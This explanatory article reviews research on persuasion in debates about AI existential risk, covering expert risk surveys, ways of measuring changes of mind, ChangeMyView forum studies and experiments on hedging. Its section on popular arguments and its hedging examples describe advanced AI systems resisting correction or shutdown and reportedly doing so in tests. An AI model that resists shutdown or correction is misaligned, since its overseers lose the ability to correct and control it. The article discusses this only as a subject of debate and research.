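# What Changes Minds in Arguments About AI Risk: Tone, Hedging, Interaction and Incivility

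## How do researchers tell whether an argument changed someone's mind?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Researchers, forecasters, executives and politicians disagree about how large the risk is, and many state their position as a "p(doom)", the probability they give to such an outcome. They argue about it in forums, lectures and briefings, and some people now argue about it with AI systems. Scholars have studied whether a cautious tone makes arguments more persuasive, whether insults backfire, and whether a long exchange does more than one good message, though mostly on other topics. All of this research depends on measuring whether people changed their minds, and every available method has a known flaw.

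### What people disagree about

The usual reference point for expert opinion is an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, and a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers fell between 0% and 70%, and still uses the 2023 survey as the human benchmark.

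*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Forecasting Research's report on a survey from May and June 2026, gives newer expert estimates of a different risk, the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures don't replace the 5% estimate, because a catastrophe on that scale can fall well short of extinction, and humanity could lose power permanently without mass death.

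Timing is also in dispute. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. When they were asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, they put the 50% point at 2116. The two questions sound similar, but the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason not to read too much into any one wording.

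*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the case for worrying about what a powerful AI system would do roughly as follows. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did with his wish. Whatever final goal the system ends up with, staying in operation and gathering resources will help it reach that goal. So when its makers notice a mistake and try to correct it or shut it down, the system resists, and if it is far more capable than they are, it succeeds. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the paper, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Other critics don't dispute the probabilities but object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today.

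Some of the disagreement about AI risk may exist because people haven't encountered certain arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. If that is right, even specialists might still be persuaded. It also means that "changing someone's mind about AI risk" can refer to several different changes. For example, a listener may come to expect powerful AI within ten years but remain quite sure that the off switch will work.

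### The features under study

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "might" in "I think an advanced AI system might resist shutdown." A booster strengthens a claim, such as "clearly" in "an advanced AI system would clearly resist shutdown." Researchers often count both by matching text against a word list. This method is quick but a little crude, because it counts "I think" as a hedge whether the speaker has doubts or is only being polite.

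Emotional intensity is how strongly the wording expresses feeling. "Everyone you love will die" and "the outcome would include human extinction" describe the same event, but the first is much more intense. Intensity often occurs with boosting, which is wording that expresses certainty, but a speaker can be certain and calm, or frightened and unsure.

Acknowledging an opponent means showing that one has heard the opposing view, for instance by restating it fairly before answering. Conversational receptiveness is a broader term for language that shows engagement with an opposing view, including acknowledgement, hedging and stated agreement. Because the term covers all three, a finding that receptive messages persuade better does not show how much the hedges contributed, if anything. A two-sided message mentions opposing arguments, whether or not it answers them. The term describes only the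 message's content, so its tone can still be cold.

Incivility means insults, name-calling, contempt or mockery aimed at a person or group, such as "only a cultist could believe that." Blunt disagreement, such as "your argument fails, because nobody would build such a system," doesn't count.

Two more features describe the exchange as a whole. Back-and-forth is how much the two sides reply to each other, as opposed to one side delivering a single message. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, meaning statements specific enough to check as true or false. "More than 2,700 AI researchers answered a survey in 2023" qualifies, while "the AI companies are reckless" is too vague. Despite its name, claim density is a count, not a rate, so a longer conversation has room for more claims.

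### Four ways to measure a change of mind

Much of the evidence on tone comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes their view, they respond with a delta (Δ) and explain why and how it changed. A program confirms each delta and ranks users by how many they have earned. Moderators require posters to give at least 500 characters of reasoning and reply promptly to challengers, and they discourage low-effort posts such as a bare link.

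In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They counted only deltas awarded by the original poster, although other readers can award them too. The original poster states an opinion and the reasons for it, several people argue against it, and the poster marks which argument worked. Researchers can then compare the wording of successful and unsuccessful replies to the same post.

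However, a delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed or whether the change lasted. People can award one for abandoning a lifelong conviction or just for conceding an exception.

Most experiments use a scale instead. Participants give a probability, or rate their agreement with a claim, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to a treated group, which hears the argument, or a control group, which doesn't, and everyone answers again. The invented numbers below show average answers to the question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?", with a follow-up a month later.

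| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Persuasive effect | | 9 | 3 |

The treated group rose by 12 points. The control group heard no argument about AI but still rose by 3 points, perhaps because an alarming story was in the news that day, or because people answer differently once they have had time to think about a question. The persuasive effect is the treated group's change minus the control group's change, or 12 − 3 = 9 points. A study without a control group would have reported 12 points, overstating the effect by a third.

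If the control group does nothing while the treated group spends ten minutes talking with a friendly AI system, the groups differ in whether they had a pleasant chat as well as in whether they heard the argument. An active control removes the first difference by giving the control group a similar conversation on an unrelated topic, such as cooking.

The simplest method is to ask people whether an argument changed their mind. Self-report takes little effort and can bring out reasons that rating scales miss, but it relies on people remembering what they thought before and answering honestly. They may say yes to seem open-minded or no out of pride. A delta on r/ChangeMyView is also a self-report, with the advantages that the poster gives it during the discussion, ties it to a particular reply and has to explain it.

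Behaviour is the hardest measure to fake. Researchers can give participants money and see how much they donate to a charity, or count who signs a petition. Acting takes money or effort, so a person who only wants to please the experimenter is less likely to do it. But donations depend on income and habit as well as belief, and some people would have donated without hearing the argument, so this measure needs a control group just as much as a rating scale does. A donation of zero doesn't show that the argument failed either, because the listener may accept the argument but distrust the charity.

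### What can go wrong

People who reply on ChangeMyView choose their own style, and those who choose differently probably differ in other ways. Careful thinkers may hedge more and also find better arguments, in which case hedged replies would win more deltas even if the hedges had no effect. Comparing two replies to the same post controls for the topic and the poster, but not for differences between the people replying.

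Whether a poster is persuaded can also affect how long an exchange lasts. Tan and colleagues counted a challenger's replies in chains between that challenger and the poster alone, and found that very long chains almost never ended in a delta. A poster who finds the second reply convincing has little reason to keep arguing, so most chains that reach a sixth reply involve posters whom the first five didn't persuade. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that persistence puts people off, and Tan and colleagues say they don't claim a causal explanation for any of their patterns. Forum data of this sort show correlation, which can still help researchers decide what to test in an experiment.

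*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) combines the other problems. It polled the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Kestin then led a conversation that included counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no control group, so this rise of about 6 points corresponds to the 12 points in the invented example, and we can't tell how much of it the arguments caused.

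Self-selection is the most visible difficulty. People who spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title aren't typical. Their median answer beforehand was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, who answered a slightly different question that didn't tell them to assume companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, so the matched results leave out half the audience. ChangeMyView has a similar problem because its posters have declared in advance that they are willing to change their minds.

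Researchers can sometimes check how much self-selection has biased their results. Critics of the 2023 expert survey suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is decent evidence that self-selection didn't distort the median much.

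A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researchers want. An audience that sees the same question before and after an hour about extinction can easily guess this. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure as a limitation and note that anonymous polling reduces it but doesn't remove it. They treat the accompanying rise in people's confidence as a sign of real belief change, which seems too quick, because a listener eager to agree with the speaker might report more confidence too. The results also differed by prior familiarity. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the 10 self-described experts did. New information would produce that pattern, but so would deference to the speaker, if newcomers defer more than experts do.

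An active control doesn't fully remove the demand effect. The treated group can probably guess which way the researchers want their views on AI to move, but people who have just discussed cooking can't, so the difference between the groups still includes the effect. Hiding the purpose of the study helps, as does asking the questions again later in a survey that looks unrelated.

Another reason to ask later is that effects fade. Durability is how much of a persuasive effect remains weeks or months afterwards. In the table above, 3 of the 9 points, or one third, remained after a month. Without a control group, the same data would show a rise of 12 points shrinking to 6, and the argument would seem to have kept half its effect. Leaving out the control group can therefore overstate an argument's effect both on the day and at the follow-up.

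### Believing, worrying and acting

Even a well-controlled experiment measures only the outcome its researchers chose. Believing that a catastrophe is likely, worrying about it and doing something about it are different outcomes, and writers on persuasion easily confuse them.

The Harvard audience's answers show that the probability people assign to a risk doesn't determine the priority they give it. Before the talk, 43% of the matched participants put the risk below 40%, yet 93% agreed with a 2023 statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least a third of them therefore thought the catastrophe less likely than not but still wanted to prioritize reducing the risk. This isn't irrational, since even a small chance of losing everything can be reason enough for alarm. Conversely, someone persuaded by the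 distraction argument can raise their p(doom) and still think that biased algorithms and misinformation deserve attention first.

Supporting a policy is a further step beyond changing a risk estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Nobody could have inferred this from a median risk estimate of 5%. Favouring a slowdown in a questionnaire also takes less commitment than giving money or changing jobs to support one. A listener whose estimate triples from 5% to 15% may donate nothing because they have heard of nothing worth funding, while another whose estimate never moves may donate the same evening because the speaker mentioned an organisation that seemed competent.

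## Which replies win on the forum ChangeMyView?

Most replies on ChangeMyView change nobody's mind, even though posters there ask to be challenged. Tan and colleagues studied discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, the people arguing against the original post, and at least one from the poster. In about 70% of these discussions, the poster never awarded a delta. Individual challengers do much worse. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports that 91.3% of users who took part in discussions of social, ethical and political questions never won one. A feature that doubles a reply's chances of winning a delta may therefore only raise them from 1% to 2%.

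### A winner and a loser under the same post

Nearly all research on this forum draws on the discussions that Tan and colleagues collected. *I understand your perspective* (2026) reports that the collection contains 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments. All of them date from before 2016, so nobody used a modern language model to write them.

Tan and colleagues wanted to know how much the wording of a reply matters, which is hard to isolate because replies also differ in what they argue. For each exchange that earned a delta, they searched the same discussion for a losing exchange whose opening reply used the most similar words. Both challengers were then answering the same person about the same opinion and, with luck, making much the same point. The measure of similarity was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in the two together:

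J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "that". Suppose someone posts that AI companies will catch any dangerous system before they sell it. One challenger answers, "Companies test systems badly under competition." Another answers, "Companies cannot test systems that deceive testers." Without the common words, the sets are:

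A = {companies, test, systems, badly, competition}

B = {companies, test, systems, deceive, testers}

The replies share three words and contain seven distinct words in total, so J = 3/7, or about 0.43. J ranges from 0 for sets with no words in common to 1 for identical sets.

These two replies would match fairly well by this measure, but one is about commercial pressure and the other is about deception. If the deception reply won, its argument may have persuaded the poster, rather than its phrasing. Tan and colleagues say only that the matching roughly puts less emphasis on what a reply argues and more on how it argues.

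They left out discussions with fewer than ten challengers and opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only ask the poster to clarify something. This left 3,456 pairs to analyse and another 807, from later months, for a single final test.

### Arriving early and staying a while

The first two challengers to reach a post were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The advantage remained when Tan and colleagues looked only at people taking part for the first time, so it does not seem to come only from experienced debaters replying sooner. Replying early may still not be persuasive in itself. By the time a tenth challenger arrives, others have probably made the best points, and the poster may already have changed their mind or left the discussion. Given a winning reply and a similar losing one, a model that used only entry order picked the winner 54.3% of the time,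 slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Challengers who replied more than once in a chain with the poster earned a delta more often than those who replied once and left, but this advantage disappeared in longer exchanges. When the challenger had replied five times, the success rate was about one in 3,000, and none of the 129 chains with six or more replies ended in a delta. Convinced posters leave early, so these figures don't show when a challenger should give up.

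Posts that drew more challengers were more likely to end in a delta, though each extra challenger added less than the one before. Posters may give in when they see how many people disagree with them, or a larger crowd may offer a wider choice of arguments. To test these explanations, Tan and colleagues looked at single branches of a discussion, where people mostly argue about one point. Among branches with two to four replies, those with a single challenger were more likely to earn a delta than those with several. This favours the explanation based on variety of arguments, though an opening reply may attract helpers because it was weak to begin with.

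### What winning replies look like

Most obviously, winning replies are longer. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) used the same matching method and published averages for winning and losing challengers, taken just before the delta.

| | Losing challengers | Winning challengers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 305 | 441 | +44% |
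| Hedges | 5.7 | 8.0 | +40% |
| Phrases such as "for example" | 1.3 | 1.9 | +46% |
| Links | 0.076 | 0.123 | +62% |
| Share of the reply's vocabulary that also appears in the post | 28.5% | 24.5% | −4 points |

Winning and losing replies contained hedges at almost the same rate, 1.82 per hundred words for the winners and 1.88 for the losers. The winners had 40% more hedges in total, but they also had 44% more words, so the higher count isn't evidence that hedging helps.

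Tan and colleagues had also found more hedges in winning replies. To control for length, they cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and compared them again. The winning replies still had more links and calmer wording, but they no longer had more hedges. Hedges as a share of all words are also not on their list of statistically significant features.

Hedging may still help persuade people despite this result. Cutting a reply removes its ending, where a challenger may well put the qualifications, and Tan and colleagues warn that a feature whose effect disappears after the cut may still matter. They also mention that a hedge could make an argument look weak or make it easier to accept, and if both happen, the average effect could be near zero. The forum data provide no evidence that hedges do anything beyond appearing in longer replies. Testing whether they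 do requires experiments that change only the hedges in a message.

The finding about calm wording is more robust, but it concerns word choice rather than tone. Tan and colleagues took published ratings of how exciting individual words are and averaged them over each reply. "Librarian" is rated as calm, for example, and "terrorism" is not. Winning replies used calmer words, particularly at the start. Because the ratings ignore tone, a measured sentence about terrorism can score as more intense than a furious one about librarians. A person arguing about human extinction will have trouble avoiding intense words however calmly they write, and the forum result doesn't show whether this makes them less persuasive.

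The best predictor was the overlap in vocabulary with the original post. Winners differed more from the poster in their content words, which carry the subject matter, but used grammatical words such as "the" and "of" more like the poster did. A natural explanation is that new content words bring in something the poster hasn't considered. Dambanemuya and colleagues describe the 2016 study as finding that similar language persuades, which is nearly the reverse, but their own averages in the table show that winners shared less of their vocabulary with the post.

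A model that used only these measures of overlap picked the winner in 65.1% of the pairs held out for the final test. A baseline that used the words in each reply was right 59.6% of the time, and choosing the longer reply did about as well. The model still chose the loser in more than a third of the pairs, so much of what makes an argument convincing isn't measured by word counts.

### Causes, examples and stories

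The kind of argument also seems to matter. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) sorted comments on the forum into six patterns of argument. Comments that mainly questioned a point's relevance or assumptions were 42% less likely to be credited with changing a view than comments built on causes and examples. This disadvantage held for topics as different as gun control and religion.

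Examples often take the form of stories. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students mark 620 posts and comments for whether they told a story, and for features such as suspense. They trained small language models on these marks and used them to score 963,253 comments from the 2013–2015 collection. Their analysis controlled for comment length and for some people winning, or awarding, more deltas than others. Comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of winning a delta. The absolute gain is small. The collection contains 11,643 deltas for just over a million comments, or about 1.1%, and 57% higher odds would raise that rate to roughly 1.8%.

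Of the features Nabhani and colleagues scored, curiosity had by far the strongest association with deltas. They define it as leaving readers intrigued by missing details of past events. Clear characters and an orderly sequence of events added very little. Surprise was associated with fewer deltas when they scored it by degree, but more when they scored it as present or absent. They suggest that the benefit shrinks as surprise increases, but a result that changes sign with the scoring method is not a sound basis for advice.

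Two earlier studies of the forum, one of them led by Nabhani, found little connection between stories and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues attribute the new result to measuring how story-like each comment is instead of sorting comments into stories and non-stories. That may be right, although their students agreed only moderately about what counted as a story. The new study's comparison is also looser than the paired one from 2016, because it compares winning comments with all the others, including brief remarks that weren't serious attempts to persuade and seldom tell a story.

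### Conceding a point

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) make the strongest case for a conciliatory style in *Change My View?*, which studies tactics rather than words and stories. They had a language model describe the tactics in each reply in a word or two. This produced more than 1,700 phrases, which they grouped into ten categories with the model's help. The model then marked which categories each reply contained. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each tactic is associated with the odds of a delta, holding the others constant. A positive coefficient means that the tactic is associated with higher odds.

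| Tactic | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

The other five tactics, including emotional appeals and displays of credibility, had no clear association with winning. A coefficient of +0.86 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a reply's chance of a delta from 10% to about 21%. This conversion is approximate because each tactic's weight in the regression can vary with a forecast of how the discussion will end.

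Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View*, a conference version of the same study, compares two replies to a poster who would rather have a well-paid job they dislike than a badly paid one they enjoy. The losing reply begins, "The problem with that line of thinking". The winning reply agrees that money makes people happier up to a point, says that enjoying the work matters more after that, and adds that the writer once turned down a better-paid offer. The winning reply is a good illustration of conceding, but it also told a personal story and introduced the idea of a threshold, and one pair can't show which of the three changed the poster's mind.

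The forum's rules require every direct reply to dispute some part of the poster's view, so a challenger's realistic choice is whether to include a concession. The coefficients therefore don't mean that agreeing works better than arguing. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022) cites related research, which found that concessions in online debates mostly either forestall a counterargument or introduce one.

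The negative figure for logic and evidence deserves little weight. With ten tactics tested at once, one p-value of 0.029 is unremarkable, and it would fail the usual correction for multiple tests, which here requires a value below 0.005. The negative figure also fits badly with the success of links and of arguments from causes and examples. Freeborn and colleagues note that the label may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well. Logical reasoning was also the most common tactic, so it must appear in many losing replies as well as winning ones.

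The other labels call for caution too. Freeborn and colleagues looked through 200 replies and thought the labels for concession and challenge were good and those for empathy moderately good, but a formal check against independent human judges was still under way. They argue that mislabelling should make the associations look weaker than they are. That holds if the mistakes are unrelated to who wins. But if the language model tends to label any well-written reply as empathetic, and well-written replies win, its mistakes would make empathy look more effective than it is.

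They also offer a theory of why conceding should work. Suppose two people would each give a claim an 80% probability if the speaker understands the subject and 30% if not. The first is 90% sure that the speaker understands it, and so gives the claim 75%. The second is only 30% sure and gives it 45%, which leaves them 30 points apart. If a well-chosen concession makes the second person 60% sure of the speaker's understanding, that person's probability for the claim also rises to 60%. The gap shrinks to 15 points, although nobody has said anything new about the claim.

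The arithmetic is correct, but Freeborn and colleagues accept that their data can't establish that concessions on the forum raise trust, or fully rule out politeness, reply length and topic as explanations.

### Does conceding win, or do winners concede?

A challenger may concede a point because the exchange is already going well. Suppose a poster softens after two replies and makes a reasonable point. The challenger answers "fair enough" and adds one more consideration, and the poster awards the delta. The concession followed the softening and might have made no difference to the outcome. If the poster had held firm, the same challenger would have had less reason to concede, and the data would contain a failed reply with no concession.

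To deal with this, a regression needs to include a measure of how well the discussion was going. Freeborn and colleagues have one in principle. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked two versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their mind. They judged these forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for no delta), so lower is better. The larger version scored 0.312, and 0.238 after they adjusted its outputs. Ignoring the conversation and always forecasting the average success rate did better than either version, before and after the adjustment.

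Adding the tactics to the forecasts improved the predictions, but the forecasts were easy to improve on because they were less accurate than simply predicting the average. The more serious problem is that forecasts this poor can't have captured much about how well the discussion was going, so the coefficient for concession may partly reflect that.

Opening replies would give a cleaner comparison, since the poster hasn't yet responded to the challenger. Dambanemuya and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hidey and others, which found that persuasive messages tended to agree with previous speakers before disagreeing. But even in opening replies, challengers don't concede at random. A challenger who shares most of a poster's values will find it easy to concede something and may also be the person most likely to persuade them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in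 Expressed Human Values* reports an association between shared values and deltas, which makes this explanation plausible. Experiments that assign concessions at random avoid this problem.

Research on challengers' positions in the network of replies has a similar difficulty. Dambanemuya and colleagues mapped who replied to whom and found that, just before the delta, winners had sent an average of 2.14 replies and received 1.37, while matched losers had sent 2.02 and received 1.52. They suggest that winners first explore other people's arguments and then combine them. Equally, convincing challengers may receive fewer replies because many replies are objections. Adding the ratio of replies sent to replies received improved prediction, and the best model could tell a random winner from a random loser about 71% of the time. But winners also drew about two extra replies after their delta, relative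 to the losers, so a prominent position is partly a result of persuading people. The data show only an association between a user's position and their persuasiveness. Dambanemuya and colleagues wrote in their 2023 draft that position "influences" persuasiveness, but changed this to "is associated with" in the version published in 2024.

Tan and colleagues also found that frequent challengers had higher success rates, but those with at least 16 attempts did no better in their later attempts than in their earlier ones. They may have taken on harder posts over time, or good persuaders may arrive with something that practice on the forum doesn't teach. If the second explanation is right, copying their phrasing may not bring the same results.

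Reputation is part of the difference. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) report what they describe as the first randomised experiment on ChangeMyView. The forum displays each challenger's number of past deltas beside their username. With the moderators' consent, the researchers hid this number for a random half of 19,965 challengers for about ten weeks from December 2020. Hiding it had no detectable effect overall, but it cut the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 41%, among challengers with 40 or more deltas and raised it by 1.2 points, or 84%, among those with 10 to 39. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers drew the boundaries between the groups after looking at the results, and the top group had only 229 people.

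*Influence via Ethos* reaches a larger conclusion without an experiment, using data from more than a million debates. It separates the effect of reputation from that of skill by using the competition that challengers faced in the past. It estimates that ten extra reputation points raise the chance of success by 31% over the platform's average. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that hiding a middling record helps, unless the benefit comes mostly from long records. Either way, the same reply can be more or less persuasive depending on the reputation score beside the writer's name. If well-known challengers also write longer and more courteous replies, some of the success that forum studies attribute to length and courtesy may be due to reputation.

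These studies' findings also agree partly because they come from the same conversations. The studies of stories, tactics and networks all draw on the 2013–2015 collection. Those of tactics and networks each analysed a subset of 3,051 posts. In the network study, 57% of the posters changed their view, nearly twice the rate in the busy discussions of the full collection. Finding a pattern again in the same threads helps check the method but doesn't show that the pattern holds for other people or in later years.

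Those other people mostly would not have volunteered to be challenged, as ChangeMyView posters do. The moderators also forbid rudeness, so the forum provides little evidence about insults. Concession might matter more to a listener who never asked for an argument and suspects the speaker's motives, or it might matter less, since a hostile listener can accept the concession and ignore the rest. Even among the volunteers, it is hard to tell who is willing to change their mind. Posters who wrote "I" changed their minds more often than those who wrote "we", but when Tan and colleagues showed people pairs of posts and asked which author would be persuaded, the guesses were no better than chance.

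## Does hedging weaken an argument?

Forum data from ChangeMyView can't show whether hedging helps. Experiments can test this directly, but their results conflict, partly because "hedging" can mean several different ways of qualifying a claim.

### Five versions of one claim

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unhedged | "AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. A far more capable system will do the same, and its makers will lose control of it." |
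| Hedged evidence | "AI systems may have resisted shutdown in tests. A far more capable system will do the same, and its makers will lose control of it." |
| Hedged inference | "AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. This suggests that a far more capable system would probably do the same, and its makers could lose control of it." |
| Numerical range | "AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. The chance that a far more capable system does the same, and its makers lose control of it, is between 10% and 30%." |
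| Unsure speaker | "I'm really not sure about any of this, but AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. I guess a far more capable system will do the same, and its makers will lose control of it." |

A speaker who hedges the evidence casts doubt on what happened in the tests, while one who hedges the inference accepts the results but doubts how much they reveal about future systems. A speaker who gives the numerical range takes a definite position, that loss of control is unlikely but far from negligible, and can state it confidently. The unsure speaker makes much the same prediction as the unhedged speaker but sounds reluctant to commit to it.

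These differences complicate any test of hedging. "Between 10% and 30%" is a weaker claim than "will", so a listener who is less alarmed by it may simply have understood it. To learn whether a cautious manner itself makes an argument less persuasive, an experiment would have to keep the stated probability the same and change only the delivery, which few experiments do.

### Hedged evidence and hedged inference

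Durik, Britt, Reynolds and Storey (2008), in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, tested whether the placement of a hedge matters by hedging either an argument's statements of data or its interpretation of the data. Readers thought worse of the argument and its source when the data were hedged, but hedging the interpretation did no comparable damage. This result implies that "may have resisted shutdown" would hurt an argument more than "this suggests". Readers expect a speaker to know what happened in a test, but nobody can know in the same way what a future system will do.

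However, the experiment mixed weak and strong hedges. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger, 2022) points out that the hedged version used "probably" and "possibly" interchangeably. Readers may have been reacting mostly to "possibly".

*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared scientific findings worded as general truths in the present tense, as reports in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants judged that both the past-tense and hedged versions applied less widely than the general one (b = −0.36 and −0.30, where b is the estimated difference in ratings). They rated the hedged version less credible than the general one (b = −0.14) and the past-tense version slightly more credible (b = 0.05). "AI systems resisted shutdown in tests" therefore looks like a better way to avoid overclaiming than "AI systems might resist shutdown",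 because it limits the claim to what the researchers observed without casting doubt on the observation. However, the gain in credibility was small, and the past tense doesn't work for predictions.

Admitting that evidence is weak can also help a speaker's reputation. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) distinguishes hedging with single words from "discourse-based hedging", in which a speaker states a limitation, such as a small sample. The review describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research with many or few such caveats, stated either by the scientist who did the research or by an outsider. When the scientist stated them, students rated both the scientist and the journalists as more trustworthy, and their ratings of expertise didn't change.

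This is compatible with the damage that Durik and colleagues found. A listener who hears "The researchers built these tests to provoke resistance" learns what is wrong with the evidence, whereas one who hears "may have resisted" is left wondering whether the speaker has read the study. The outcomes also differ, because trusting a scientist more isn't the same as believing the finding. A candid scientist could gain trust while persuading fewer people that a food prevents cancer.

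Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, found that hedging had contrasting effects on an argument's rated quality and its power to persuade. If an experiment measures only how good people think an argument is, its results could be misleading about whether the argument persuades them.

### "I believe" and "I guess"

Oba and Berger's six studies are the most detailed test of individual hedges. They sort hedges by the likelihood they suggest ("probably" ranks above "possibly") and by whether their perspective is personal ("it seems to me") or general ("it seems").

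In the researchers' first experiment on actual choices, 111 people picked one of two travel articles to read. One article took longer to read and paid no extra, but it came with a recommendation, supposedly from an earlier participant. Only the wording of the recommendation varied. A second experiment, also with 111 people, used the same design.

| Recommendation | Chose the longer article |
|---|---|
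| First experiment | |
| "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Second experiment | |
| "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

The drop from 63% to 20% is large enough to take seriously even in a small sample. The unsure speaker in the AI example also says "I guess", which, on this evidence, is a poor choice of words.

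Oba and Berger also conclude that stronger and more personal hedges don't make an argument less persuasive. But only about 37 people heard each version, so the identical 63% figures are compatible with a true loss of up to about 20 percentage points from saying "I believe". "Looks to me like" did 19 points better than "looks like", but with so few people, that difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.10).

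A larger experiment also found a difference between personal and general hedges. The researchers asked 400 people to imagine shopping for a product such as a blender and hearing someone's opinion of it. On a seven-point scale of persuasion, the personal hedges "I'd argue" and "it feels to me like" averaged 4.86, while the general hedges "arguably" and "it feels like" averaged 4.38. Hedges that suggested a higher likelihood were also more persuasive than those that suggested a lower one, averaging 4.91 against 4.25. The experiment didn't test an unhedged opinion, so it doesn't show whether any hedge is more persuasive than none.

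Their explanation is that listeners infer confidence from the wording. Someone who says "I'd argue" presents the opinion as their own, which suggests they are willing to defend it. This fits the results of a further experiment, in which 527 people judged a speaker's claim that a used car was in good shape. When the speaker was a trusted mechanic, the claim scored 4.88 with "almost certainly" and 4.53 with "it feels like". When the speaker knew little about cars, listeners had little reason to care how sure the speaker was, and the hedge made almost no difference (3.64 and 3.68).

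In the later, published version of this research, which adds an analysis of millions of online reviews, Oba and colleagues report that hedging can protect a speaker from backlash without making them less persuasive. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, reach the opposite conclusion. So a speaker who hedges mainly to protect themselves in case they're wrong can't count on it working.

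Other studies agree that hedges can do harm, but not always. Hosman and Siltanen (2011), in *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, varied hedges, argument quality, and tag questions such as "isn't it?". They found effects for tag questions and argument quality but none for hedges. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* (2025) found that hedges made speakers seem less knowledgeable whatever their level of authority, while boosters such as "clearly" did not make them seem more knowledgeable. If this carries over to arguments about AI risk, cutting "I guess" may make a speaker seem more knowledgeable, but adding "clearly" won't.

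### Should experts sound less certain?

For some years, the best-known exception to the rule that confidence persuades came from *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010). In three experiments on consumer recommendations, experts were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain, while non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain. The paper's explanation is that an uncertain expert or a confident amateur surprises readers, who then pay more attention to the message, and this makes it more persuasive if its arguments are strong.

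The finding has not held up, although it would have been convenient advice for AI researchers, many of whom are uncertain. Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people, using a method they had committed to in advance. FORRT, a project that keeps a database of replications, lists no other attempt and records this one as failed.

They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. For experts, certainty raised persuasion by d = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), the reverse of the original result. For non-experts, the estimate was 0.10, and the interval included zero. The two intervals overlap so much that the data don't show that certainty helps experts more than non-experts.

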